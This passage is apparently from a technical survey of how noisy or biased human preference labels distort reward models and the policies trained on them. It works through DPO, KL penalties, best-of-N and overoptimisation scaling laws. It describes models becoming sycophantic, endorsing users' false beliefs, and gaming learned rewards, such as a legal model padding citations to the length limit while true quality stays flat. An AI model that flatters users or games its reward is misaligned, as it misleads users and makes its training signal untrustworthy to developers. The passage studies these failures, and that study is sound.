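A real reward model estimates thousands of parameters, so its error differs from response to response. In the linear case, if z is the difference between two responses' features, the variance of the estimated reward gap is approximately zᵀI⁻¹z/n. Here n is the number of comparisons, and the Fisher information matrix I measures how much information an average comparison provides about each direction in feature space. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives the contribution of one comparison as p(1 − p)zzᵀ, so a comparison adds almost no information if its outcome is nearly certain or the two responses have nearly the same features. The error is therefore largest for differences that the annotators rarely saw. The error for every difference shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

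In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) estimated how annotators' reliability varies using PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries. They turned the ratings into 42,306 comparisons and trained on 80% of them. Their model assumes that everyone shares one true reward but differs in reliability, so it multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a factor that depends on the annotator's background. The factor is zero for someone who guesses and negative for someone who tends to choose the worse response. They estimated that annotators aged 55 to 64 and those somewhat familiar with language models were more reliable than the baseline groups, while those unsure whether they had ever used one were less reliable.

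They then scored answers from two language models to 805 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval for each reward gap. Two film reviews scored 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap ran from −1.14 to 1.18. Two cocktail recipes differed by 1.55, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71. In these examples, a gap had to exceed about 1.2 for its interval to exclude zero and show which answer was better, although a one-point gap already corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer. When prompts counted as wins or losses only if their intervals excluded zero, one model had just six more wins than losses across all 805 prompts. Narrowing the intervals from ±1.16 to ±0.25 would take more than twenty times as many comparisons.

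These intervals are probably too wide. The calculation adds the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent, because the answers came from different models. But both scores use the same fitted parameters, and any error common to both cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The intervals also leave out any error in the features from the underlying network, which makes them narrower than they would otherwise be.

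Retraining part of a reward model on the same labels is another way to see the error. Banerjee and colleagues trained a reward model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 comparisons and froze everything except its last layer. They then trained ten versions of that layer in parallel, with the same labels and settings. For the preferred responses in four benchmark datasets, the variance across the ten versions' scores averaged more than 4 in each dataset, a standard deviation of about 2. Part of that could be a harmless constant added to all of one version's scores for a prompt, so the researchers also examined the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. The ten versions disagreed substantially on that too. Poor training doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), reported a benchmark score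 of 69.4 for the ensemble, within the range of other models of its size.

Unlike the differences in the Sydney example, those among the ten versions seem to come mainly from their starting values. Fitting the last layer on frozen features is a logistic regression, so repeated fits to the same labels should converge to the same answer wherever the labels determine one. But these ten had only half a pass over the data, and they appear to have received identical batches. The experiment therefore measures randomness in training but not randomness in the labels. A team that also collected new comparisons would see both. The source of the errors makes no difference to the policy, because once the developers pick one of the ten, its particular errors stay fixed for the whole run. Averaging the ten instead would reduce the error from training randomness, but not the errors that all ten inherit from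 their shared labels.

### What more labels leave in place

The reward error is the sum of two parts:

(fit from n comparisons − fit from unlimited comparisons) + (fit from unlimited comparisons − true reward)

The first bracketed term shrinks as n grows, but the second doesn't depend on n. Random flips increase both terms because they make labels less informative and distort the gaps. Noise that depends on the content of a response mainly increases the second term.

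Suppose annotators lean towards longer answers, so that they prefer y₁ with probability σ(Δr + cΔL), where Δr is the true reward gap, ΔL is the difference in length and c is the strength of the lean. These choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with r + cL as the reward. With unlimited labels, the reward model would learn exactly that function, and testing it on held-out labels from the same annotators would not reveal the bias. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers liked web addresses without checking them, and a reward model would learn that preference in the same way.

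Labelling errors that all lean in one direction do serious harm at far lower rates than random errors. In the Sydney example, annotators should prefer agreement 38% of the time. To produce the faulty reward model of the earlier sections, which scored agreement half a point above correction, they would have to prefer it 62% of the time, which takes changing about a quarter of all labels from correction to agreement. If the same number of labels were flipped at random, correction would still score higher, by 0.25 points instead of 0.5. There is evidence that annotators lean towards agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to win.

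Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators who label distressing material for long periods, under pressure and with little support, start to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. This bias would come and go with the annotator's condition. If a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in that state, and they are more likely to choose such a response by δ, the overall probability of choosing it rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted gap shifts by 0.12. The table compares this shift with the chance error in the gap, assuming independent labels on pairs that unaffected annotators would split evenly.

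| Comparisons | Typical chance error | Shift from rater state | Combined error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Beyond a few hundred comparisons of this kind, further labels mostly make the reward model more certain of the wrong value.

Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of prompts may also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for clustered samples, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to get the effective sample size, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between their judgments. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a workforce of 1,000 amounts to about 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift much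 harder to detect. With one label per person, the standard error would be 7 percentage points, more than twice the 3-point shift an auditor would be looking for.

These values are illustrative, and the paper contains no data from annotators. It does say that the idea would be undermined if labels stayed stable over a session and over calendar time, once an auditor had allowed for changes in topic, model version and instructions. It also predicts that the preference for validating responses grows with an annotator's exposure to distressing content, which only the companies that hold annotator-level records can test. Outsiders can check whether released models are unusually validating on prompts about distress or loneliness, but a company that wanted a warmer product could have produced the same pattern on purpose.

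An experiment with driving videos suggests that annotators' circumstances can shift their labels. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of videos of a self-driving car, one showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video. After exclusions, each group had 46 people. Those who had seen the crashes chose cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video, and the analysis kept only answers given with extreme confidence. Watching one driving video is also very different from spending a shift rating text. Still, the experiment moved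 labels in a predictable direction without changing the pairs. If every annotator on a project saw the same misleading introduction, hiring more of them would not cancel its effect.

Groups with different tastes produce an error of this kind even when every annotator labels honestly. Suppose 60% of annotators find a short answer two points better than a long one, and the other 40% find it two points worse. Short answers win 58% of comparisons, and the fitted gap is 0.31 in their favour, which matches neither group's view. With the proportions reversed, the gap would be 0.31 in favour of long answers. Which length the reward model favours therefore depends on whom the developers hired, and labels from more people in the same proportions only make the estimate of the gap more precise. In practice, a split may not even show up as a small gap, as with the reward models that Zhang and colleagues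 tested.

The size of the reward error here depends on whose preferences define the true reward. The fitted gap is 1.69 too small for the 60% and 2.31 too large for the 40%. The survey by Liu and colleagues treats the choice of whose preferences to use as a decision to make before fitting, and lists an average over everyone, a separate score for each group, a personal score for each user and a robust compromise as possible targets. Weighting annotators by reliability, as in the PRISM study, doesn't settle this choice, because the method assumes a single true reward and would treat a consistent minority as unreliable.

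### The same flips at every pass in DPO

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to freeze, so label errors affect the policy directly. Whether a randomly flipped label causes jitter or drift depends on how many passes training makes through the data.

During a single pass in random order, each label appears once, and whether it is flipped is independent of everything that came before. The average update already includes the expected effect of flips, which is to shrink the gaps. The remaining variation, from which particular labels are flipped, is martingale-difference noise and adds only jitter. On the second pass, the same pairs return with the same flips, and the policy's parameters already reflect them. Reshuffling the data doesn't change the labels. With more passes, the policy approaches the best fit to this particular set of labels, including its chance errors.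 If 14 of 25 labels favour agreeing about Sydney, β is 0.5 and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, DPO settles at an agreement rate of 29%, whereas the true reward would have led to 8%.

The DPO loss also gives wrong labels more weight as the policy learns to favour the better response. Let m be the margin by which the policy favours the recorded winner, defined as β times the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to the reference policy. Each pair's contribution to the update is proportional to σ(−m). Once the policy favours the better response by a margin of 2, a correct label has a weight of 0.12 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.88. For a group of similar pairs with an obvious winner and 20% of labels flipped, the contributions from correct and flipped labels cancel at a margin of log 4, or 1.39, which is the ceiling in the table of shrunken gaps.

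That balance requires the policy to treat the pairs alike. A large network can instead learn each pair separately, and then the correct labels on other pairs no longer offset a flipped one. The loss for a single pair, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows, so every further pass widens the margin in favour of the wrong response. Reward models can memorise labels in the same way, and Banerjee and Gopalan note that developers usually stop after one or two passes to avoid it. With a separate reward model, developers can stop fitting it early and still train the policy against it for thousands of updates. In DPO, every extra pass that trains the policy further also makes it more likely to memorise the flipped labels.

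## How does a fixed reward error move the policy?

The closed-form optimum for penalised training tells us how far a fixed error in the reward model can take the policy.

### The error divided by β

The optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). The normalising constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

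If the reward model overrates y₁ by δ and scores y₂ correctly, the right-hand side is multiplied by exp(δ/β). The odds of a group of responses that share the error are multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose 20% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, flattery deserves no extra reward, and the reward model overrates it by 0.1. Training on the true reward would leave flattery at 20%. At β = 0.1, the error multiplies the odds of flattery by e, from 0.25 to 0.68, so the optimal policy flatters 40% of the time. At β = 0.05, it flatters 65% of the time. An error of 0.1 corresponds to annotators choosing the flattering response only 52.5% of the time when the two responses are equally good. An auditor would need about 1,600 such comparisons for this bias to reach two standard errors.

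| β | Factor on the odds | Flattery at the optimum | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 97% | 1.45 |

The last column shows only the divergence due to flattery. It is small, so a developer who watched the total divergence could miss a doubling of flattery.

Lowering β amplifies reward errors as much as real differences in quality. A response that is truly better by 0.1 gains the same factor as one that the reward model overrates by 0.1, so a β low enough to teach the policy small differences in quality also magnifies small errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error common to every response does no harm, because the ranking stays correct.

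### Which traits rise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the change in any trait from the same optimum. Let g(y) measure the trait in response y, for example 1 if the response flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Their paper uses the symbol β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. With β as the KL coefficient, their identity is

average of g under π* − average of g under π_ref = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

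The covariance is over the reference policy's responses to one prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same responses. The average of g under π* equals the reference average of g · exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the reference average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z. A trait therefore rises exactly when responses that have it tend to have larger weights exp(r/β).

A trait can become more common without causing the high scores. If flattering responses happen to be longer and the reward model gives longer responses higher scores, flattery increases even though it doesn't affect the score itself. But raising the scores of all responses to prompts that invite flattery by the same amount would leave the rate of flattery unchanged.

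When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the trait is approximately Cov_ref(g, r)/β. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, this becomes

p(1 − p) · (mean reward gap) / β

where p is the trait's rate under the reference policy and the mean reward gap is the average score of responses with the trait minus the average score of those without it. In the flattery example the approximation gives 23% at β = 0.5, which is correct to the nearest point, but 52% at β = 0.05, where the exact answer is 65%.

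The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a base rate of 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy that stays confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes has almost no sycophancy to amplify. This protection weakens as β falls. If the reference policy flatters 1% of the time, the error of 0.1 raises flattery to 2.7% at β = 0.1, but to 60% at β = 0.02.

A version of the covariance rule also holds at intermediate values of 1/β. As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average of g changes at the rate Cov(g, r), computed over that policy's responses at the current β. Biologists call this relation between selection and traits the Price equation.

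### Why stronger optimisation can reverse the direction

The mean reward gap determines which way the policy moves only when β is large. At small β, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few responses with very high scores can outweigh the mean gap.

This example swaps the two groups in a construction from Shapira and colleagues. Suppose every response that corrects the user scores 1. Of the responses that agree with the user, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, so agreement has a lower average score, 0.3. The reference policy agrees 20% of the time. At β = 2, the optimal policy agrees 17% of the time, in line with agreement's lower average. At β = 0.5, it agrees 58% of the time, and nearly all of that agreement comes from the high-scoring responses, which made up 2% of the reference policy's output. Agreement rises above the reference rate when β is below about 1.07.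 A developer who tested this reward model with a strong KL penalty would see sycophancy fall, and might then relax the penalty enough to make it rise.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy on it. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a trait is then

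N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

where U(y) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. A response wins if the other N − 1 all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1). Only the ranking matters, so the size of a score gap makes no difference. If every flattering response outscored every other response by a thousandth of a point, best-of-4 would flatter 59% of the time and best-of-16 would flatter 97% of the time. Label flips that shrink score gaps without changing the order would weaken penalised training at a given β but would leave best-of-N unchanged.

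### From annotator bias to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues apply the identity to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a user's false belief, and trace it to the annotators. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create a reward gap between the two groups. B is the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response. If the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and labels are unlimited, the mean reward gap equals B. With a large β, the agreement rate then changes by about p(1 − p)B/β. In the Sydney example, annotators preferred agreement 62% of the time, so B and the reward gap were both 0.5.

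The overall win rate of agreeing responses can give the wrong sign for B. This is because B averages log-odds, which give more weight to a response that nearly always loses than to one that wins slightly more than half the time. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each win 60% of their comparisons and the tenth wins only 1%. Agreeing responses then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet B is −0.09, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement. As optimisation gets stronger, the policy soon stops producing the responses that nearly always lose, and for any β below about 10 the optimal policy agrees more than the reference policy did. At β = 0.5, the agreement rate rises from 20% to 34%. In this case, the win rate predicts the practical outcome better than the mean gap B does.

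When the choices do not follow Bradley-Terry, as happens after random label flips, B and the reward gap can differ. If the actual and fitted preference probabilities on these pairs all lie between c and 1 − c, and the fitted ones miss the actual ones by e on average, the gap is at least B − e/(c(1 − c)). With c = 0.1 and e = 0.02, a B above 0.22 guarantees that the reward model favours agreement. When B is below e/(c(1 − c)), the gap can be negative even if B is positive. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which B is 0.32 and the fitted gap is −0.07.

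Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators might favour agreeing responses. An annotator may find the agreeing response kinder or more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. The second reason would matter most when the person who writes the prompt also labels the responses, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did for Bai and colleagues. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic policies than having someone else label the responses, but they did not test it.

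### What the experiments found

To see how common positive reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used SycophancyEval, a benchmark that adds a user's opinion to factual questions. Most of the questions come from the public datasets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The researchers generated 128 responses to each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's stance in half and to put accuracy first in the other half. They scored the responses with three public reward models of 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

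Responses that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Some of the gap may reflect style, since the two instructions could also have changed a response's length or warmth, and the researchers controlled for neither.

These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but sycophancy can still rise on average. Suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time on every prompt, and agreeing scores half a point higher than correcting on 35% of prompts and half a point lower on the rest. The optimal policy's average agreement rate is still about 20% at β = 0.5, but it is 34% at β = 0.1, where the policy agrees almost always on the first group of prompts and almost never on the second. The average rises because agreement can increase by up to 80 percentage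 points on the first group but fall by at most 20 on the second.

The researchers next tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by sign and applied best-of-N to a Llama 3 model that had been fine-tuned on example responses but not yet on preferences. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative one. Some agreement was likely because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the responses. The test still shows that gaps measured on one model's instructed responses can predict the direction of change in another model's uninstructed responses. A publicly released version of the same Llama model, trained further with PPO, was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. The researchers did not run that training, so they could not vary its reward or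 its β. Both tests check only the direction of the change, not the size that the identity predicts.

The paper also derives a correction. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy, one is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum. Developers would reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing response to a prompt that contains a false belief:

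λ = max(0, β log(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses. In the flattery example, the same formula gives λ = 0.1, which cancels the error exactly. In the Sydney example with β = 0.5, it gives λ = 0.5. This penalty stops the error from raising agreement but holds it at 20%, whereas the true reward would have lowered it to 8%.

Computing λ separately for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. Both versions need a detector that recognises agreement, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a similar signal from the reward.

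### Why accuracy is a poor guide

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs measures how often it ranks them correctly, but drift depends on which responses the errors favour. If the learned reward is the true reward plus an error, the resulting drift in a trait's average value is, to first order, Cov_ref(g, error)/β, where g measures the trait, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and the covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses. Errors uncorrelated with the trait add nothing to this first-order drift, however many pairs they misrank. At smaller β, though, such errors do have an effect if they vary more among responses with the trait.

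In the flattery example, by contrast, the reward model makes few ranking mistakes, but the effect is large. Suppose the true reward gap between two randomly chosen responses is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. Overrating flattery by 0.1 reverses a ranking only when one response flatters, the other doesn't, and the flattering one is worse by less than 0.1. This happens in 1.3% of all pairs. The error could therefore reduce the reward model's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and double the policy's rate of flattery at β = 0.1.

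Reward errors on rare responses are even harder to detect. If the reference policy gives a certain response once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model overrates it by one point, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 69% of the time. About one in 5,000 random test pairs would include it.

An overrated response may stay rare throughout training if it starts out improbable. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO. These methods push a response up or down in proportion to its advantage multiplied by its current probability, so improbable responses change very slowly at first. In a simple case with two responses, separate parameters for each and no KL penalty, an overrated response that starts at a probability of one in 10,000 takes about 1,500 times as long to reach 50% as one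 that starts at 20%. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on responses below a certain probability barely change the policy within a fixed training time. That threshold shrinks exponentially as the training time grows, so long runs have less protection. A rare response can also rise faster if it shares features with common ones that the reward model favours.

Other errors in their analysis do little damage or even help. An error on a response that still scores below the policy's average is usually harmless, because training makes that response less likely anyway. Underrating a mediocre response can help if that response is much more common than the best one. Training on the true reward can first concentrate the policy on the mediocre response and stall there, whereas underrating it lets the policy move straight to the best one.

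Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model to stand in for the true reward. They correlated the gain in true reward with the reward model's accuracy, and with variants of accuracy that ignored some of the harmless mistakes. The variants usually predicted the gain better, but no correlation reached 0.4 and some were negative.

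A reward model can also rank responses perfectly and still train the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Setting g equal to the learned reward in the covariance rule shows that, as 1/β rises, the average learned reward increases at a rate equal to the reward variance. If the likely responses all score nearly the same, the objective is almost flat. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance.

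They tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, again using another reward model in place of the true reward. They trained some reward models on comparisons of the policy's own responses and others on comparisons of responses in an existing dataset. They also made an artificial reward that kept the true ranking but compressed the differences. All the rewards were on a common scale.

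| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Model trained on the dataset's responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, compressed differences | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), training on one learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them designed to be accurate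 and flat, so their exact values mean little. In longer runs, the learned reward models lost their advantage because the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

High reward variance speeds up every policy change that raises the reward model's score, including unwanted changes. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. Variance also depends on the policy, since a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but similar scores to another's. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, the best reward model depended on the starting policy.

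### When the learned reward rises and the true reward falls

The covariance rule also applies when the trait is the true reward. As 1/β rises, the true reward improves as long as it covaries positively with the learned reward over the current policy's responses. It peaks when that covariance reaches zero and declines if the covariance turns negative. The learned reward keeps rising because its covariance with itself cannot be negative.

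Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this curve carefully. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators and defined the true reward. Its labels trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the researchers then optimised policies against those with PPO or best-of-N. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true reward followed

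- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N
- d(a − b·log d) for PPO

where a and b are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Larger policies gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence. Changing the KL penalty in PPO did not change the true reward at a given divergence, so the penalty acted much like stopping early.

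Normally distributed scores would produce the initial rise in proportion to d. If the true reward has variance s² under the reference policy and the reward model is perfect, weighting by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by s²/β at a divergence of s²/(2β²). The gain is therefore s√2 times d.

If each response's score has an independent, normally distributed error with variance v, the learned reward rises by (s² + v)/β, while the true reward still rises by s²/β. The learned reward therefore overstates the improvement by v/β, but the policy never gets worse. Gao and colleagues derive a similar result and conclude that the decline they observed needs another explanation, such as errors with a different distribution or errors related to quality.

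Later work found the same rise and fall in other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the true reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection methods such as best-of-N, where the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

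*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a training run for a legal reasoning model in which the training reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. Citations and legal jargon became more common, and the model's outputs grew to the length limit. The correlation between the two rewards stayed near zero during the run, and the covariance rule predicts no change in the true reward when that correlation is zero.

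Gao and colleagues had found no simple law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a policy allowed a KL divergence of K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Intuitively, M matters because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in the paper's model the labels give no information about any others. The best of 2M normally distributed rewards lies about s√(2 log 2M) above the average. Developers should therefore let K grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

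Aouad and colleagues tested the law by using a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true reward and training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely separate the two. They then drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them, mostly on close pairs. The law still explained at least about 95% of the variation.

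The experiments selected or re-weighted responses from a fixed policy without training a policy. The labels also came from the same model that defined the true reward, so they contained only random noise. If annotators shared a bias, the largest safe divergence would eventually stop growing with M.

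## When does noise that averages to zero still change behaviour?

An error that favours a trait on average pushes the policy towards that trait. An error that averages to zero has no such first-order effect but can still change behaviour, because the spread of the noise affects training as well as its mean. Some of the mechanisms below occur only when the error persists across scorings, while others occur even when the noise is redrawn each time.

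| Mechanism | Is fresh noise enough? | Effect of a smaller step size α |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are noisier for one class of responses | In best-of-N selection, yes; penalised training needs persistent error | None |
| Equal steps in the parameters change probabilities unequally | Yes | Shrinks the push in proportion to α, relative to a bias |
| Normalised advantages | Yes, if the noise differs between responses | None |
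| Clipped updates | Yes | Fewer tokens reach the limits |
| Nothing holds a trait in place | Yes | Separate runs part more slowly |

### The class with the noisier scores

At β = 0.1, a reward model that overrates a response by 0.1 multiplies its weight in the optimal policy by 2.72, and one that underrates it by 0.1 multiplies its weight by 0.37. These factors average 1.54, so a class split equally between overrated and underrated responses gains weight even though its average error is zero.

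For persistent errors that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the average factor is

average of exp(error/β) = exp(s²/(2β²))

Suppose the reference policy splits its output evenly between two classes of equally good responses, and s is 0.10 in one class and 0.05 in the other. At β = 0.1 the factors are 1.65 and 1.13, so the split becomes 59 to 41 in favour of the noisier class. At β = 0.05 the factors are 7.39 and 1.65, and the split becomes 82 to 18.

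The log-odds of the noisier class rise by (s₁² − s₂²)/(2β²). Halving β therefore quadruples this shift, while it only doubles the shift from an average bias. In this example, the difference in noise between the classes has the same effect as overrating every response in the noisier class by 0.0375 when β = 0.1, or by 0.075 when β = 0.05.

The spread of the noise can easily differ between kinds of response, because a kind with a quarter as many comparisons has chance errors about twice as large. Other things being equal, penalised training therefore favours the kinds of response that annotators saw least.

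The errors must differ between responses within the class. If all its responses share one error, the class becomes more or less likely depending on the sign of that error, which is random. Training must also sample the overrated responses and raise their probability separately from that of similar responses. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy's responses from the noisier class have an average error of s²/β = 0.2, which is two standard deviations above zero. Before fine-tuning, only about one in 44 responses from that class has an error that large, so a policy that samples few responses per prompt would probably shift less than the formula predicts.

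Fresh noise has no such effect on penalised training when the update is proportional to the score, because no response stays overrated long enough for the policy to shift towards it.

### Noise that outweighs quality in best-of-N

Fresh noise does affect best-of-N selection, because the method scores each candidate once and keeps the one with the highest score. With the same two classes and noise levels, best-of-16 picks a response from the noisier class 84% of the time. If developers then fine-tune the policy on the selected responses, the training data reflects noise that would have averaged out over repeated scorings.

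A large enough difference in noise can even outweigh a difference in quality. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for normally distributed errors whose standard deviation σ depends on the true reward R. The log-density of the score S is −(S − R)²/(2σ²), plus a term that doesn't involve S. Expanding the square gives an S² term whose coefficient depends only on σ, and an S term whose coefficient also depends on R. At high enough scores the S² term dominates, so the responses with the noisiest scores are selected however good or bad they are. As N grows, the average true reward of the selected responses approaches the true reward at which scores are noisiest, which may be lower than the average from picking at random.

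For example, suppose half the responses are good, with a true reward of 1 and noise of 0.5, and the other half are bad, with a true reward of 0 and noise of 1. Of the responses that score above 1.5, 70% are good. Above 2, half are good, and above 3, only 2% are. Only about one in 1,450 responses scores above 3, so a developer who tried a few dozen samples per prompt would have little warning that the top score among several thousand would usually belong to a bad response.

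The unequal noise is essential here. Gui and colleagues show that a larger N never hurts if the errors are normally distributed, have the same spread everywhere and are independent of the true reward. They also simulated errors that were largest for the worst responses, at six levels of correlation between score and true reward. In four of the six cases, the true reward fell as N rose towards 512, and the largest fall took it below the reward from random selection. In one of those four cases, the reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

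Real reward models looked better in tests by Gui and colleagues, who examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model with 32 responses per prompt. They found few failures among the top-scoring responses, all of them in code generation. But a pool of 32 can't reveal errors that only matter when choosing from more responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested up to 512 responses per prompt on grade-school maths problems, and accuracy peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5%. With a penalty for responses unlike the policy's typical output, accuracy at 512 was 81.1%. This is consistent with reward models erring most on unusual responses, but it doesn't show whether they make larger random errors on those responses or consistently overrate them.

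### Equal steps, unequal changes in probability

In training by gradient updates, fresh noise can change the average probability of an answer even when it leaves the average parameters unchanged. Suppose a policy gives one of two answers, and answer A has a probability of 20%. Raising the log-odds of A by 0.5 takes its probability to 29%, while lowering them by 0.5 takes it to 13%. The average is 21%, so equally likely steps up and down make answer A slightly more common on average.

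To find the size of this push, suppose that both answers have the same true reward, so that the advantage is nothing but fresh noise ξ with variance s². When the policy samples answer A, the update changes θ by αξ(1 − p). When it samples the other answer, the update changes θ by −αξp. The average change in θ is zero, and the average squared change is α²s²p(1 − p). The second derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so to leading order the expected change in p per update is

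½α²s²p²(1 − p)²(1 − 2p)

This push moves p towards 50%. A reward bias b in favour of answer A changes p by αb · p²(1 − p)² per update, so the ratio of the noise push to the bias push is αs²(1 − 2p)/(2b). With p = 0.2, s = 1 and b = 0.1, the noise push is 30% of the bias push at α = 0.1, and 3% at α = 0.01. Averaging each update over 128 responses would divide the noise push by a further 128 and leave the bias push unchanged. Real training uses small steps and large batches, so this mechanism probably matters little in any single direction.

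The same curvature changes how certain a policy is. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated how random rewards affect entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible responses. To leading order, the expected change is proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible answers, entropy falls on average if the more likely answer has a probability below 82.4%, and rises if the probability is above that. At p = 0.2, noise therefore, on average, makes both the less likely answer more common and the policy more certain. Both are possible because the average covers many runs, some of which have moved close to certainty in one answer or the other.

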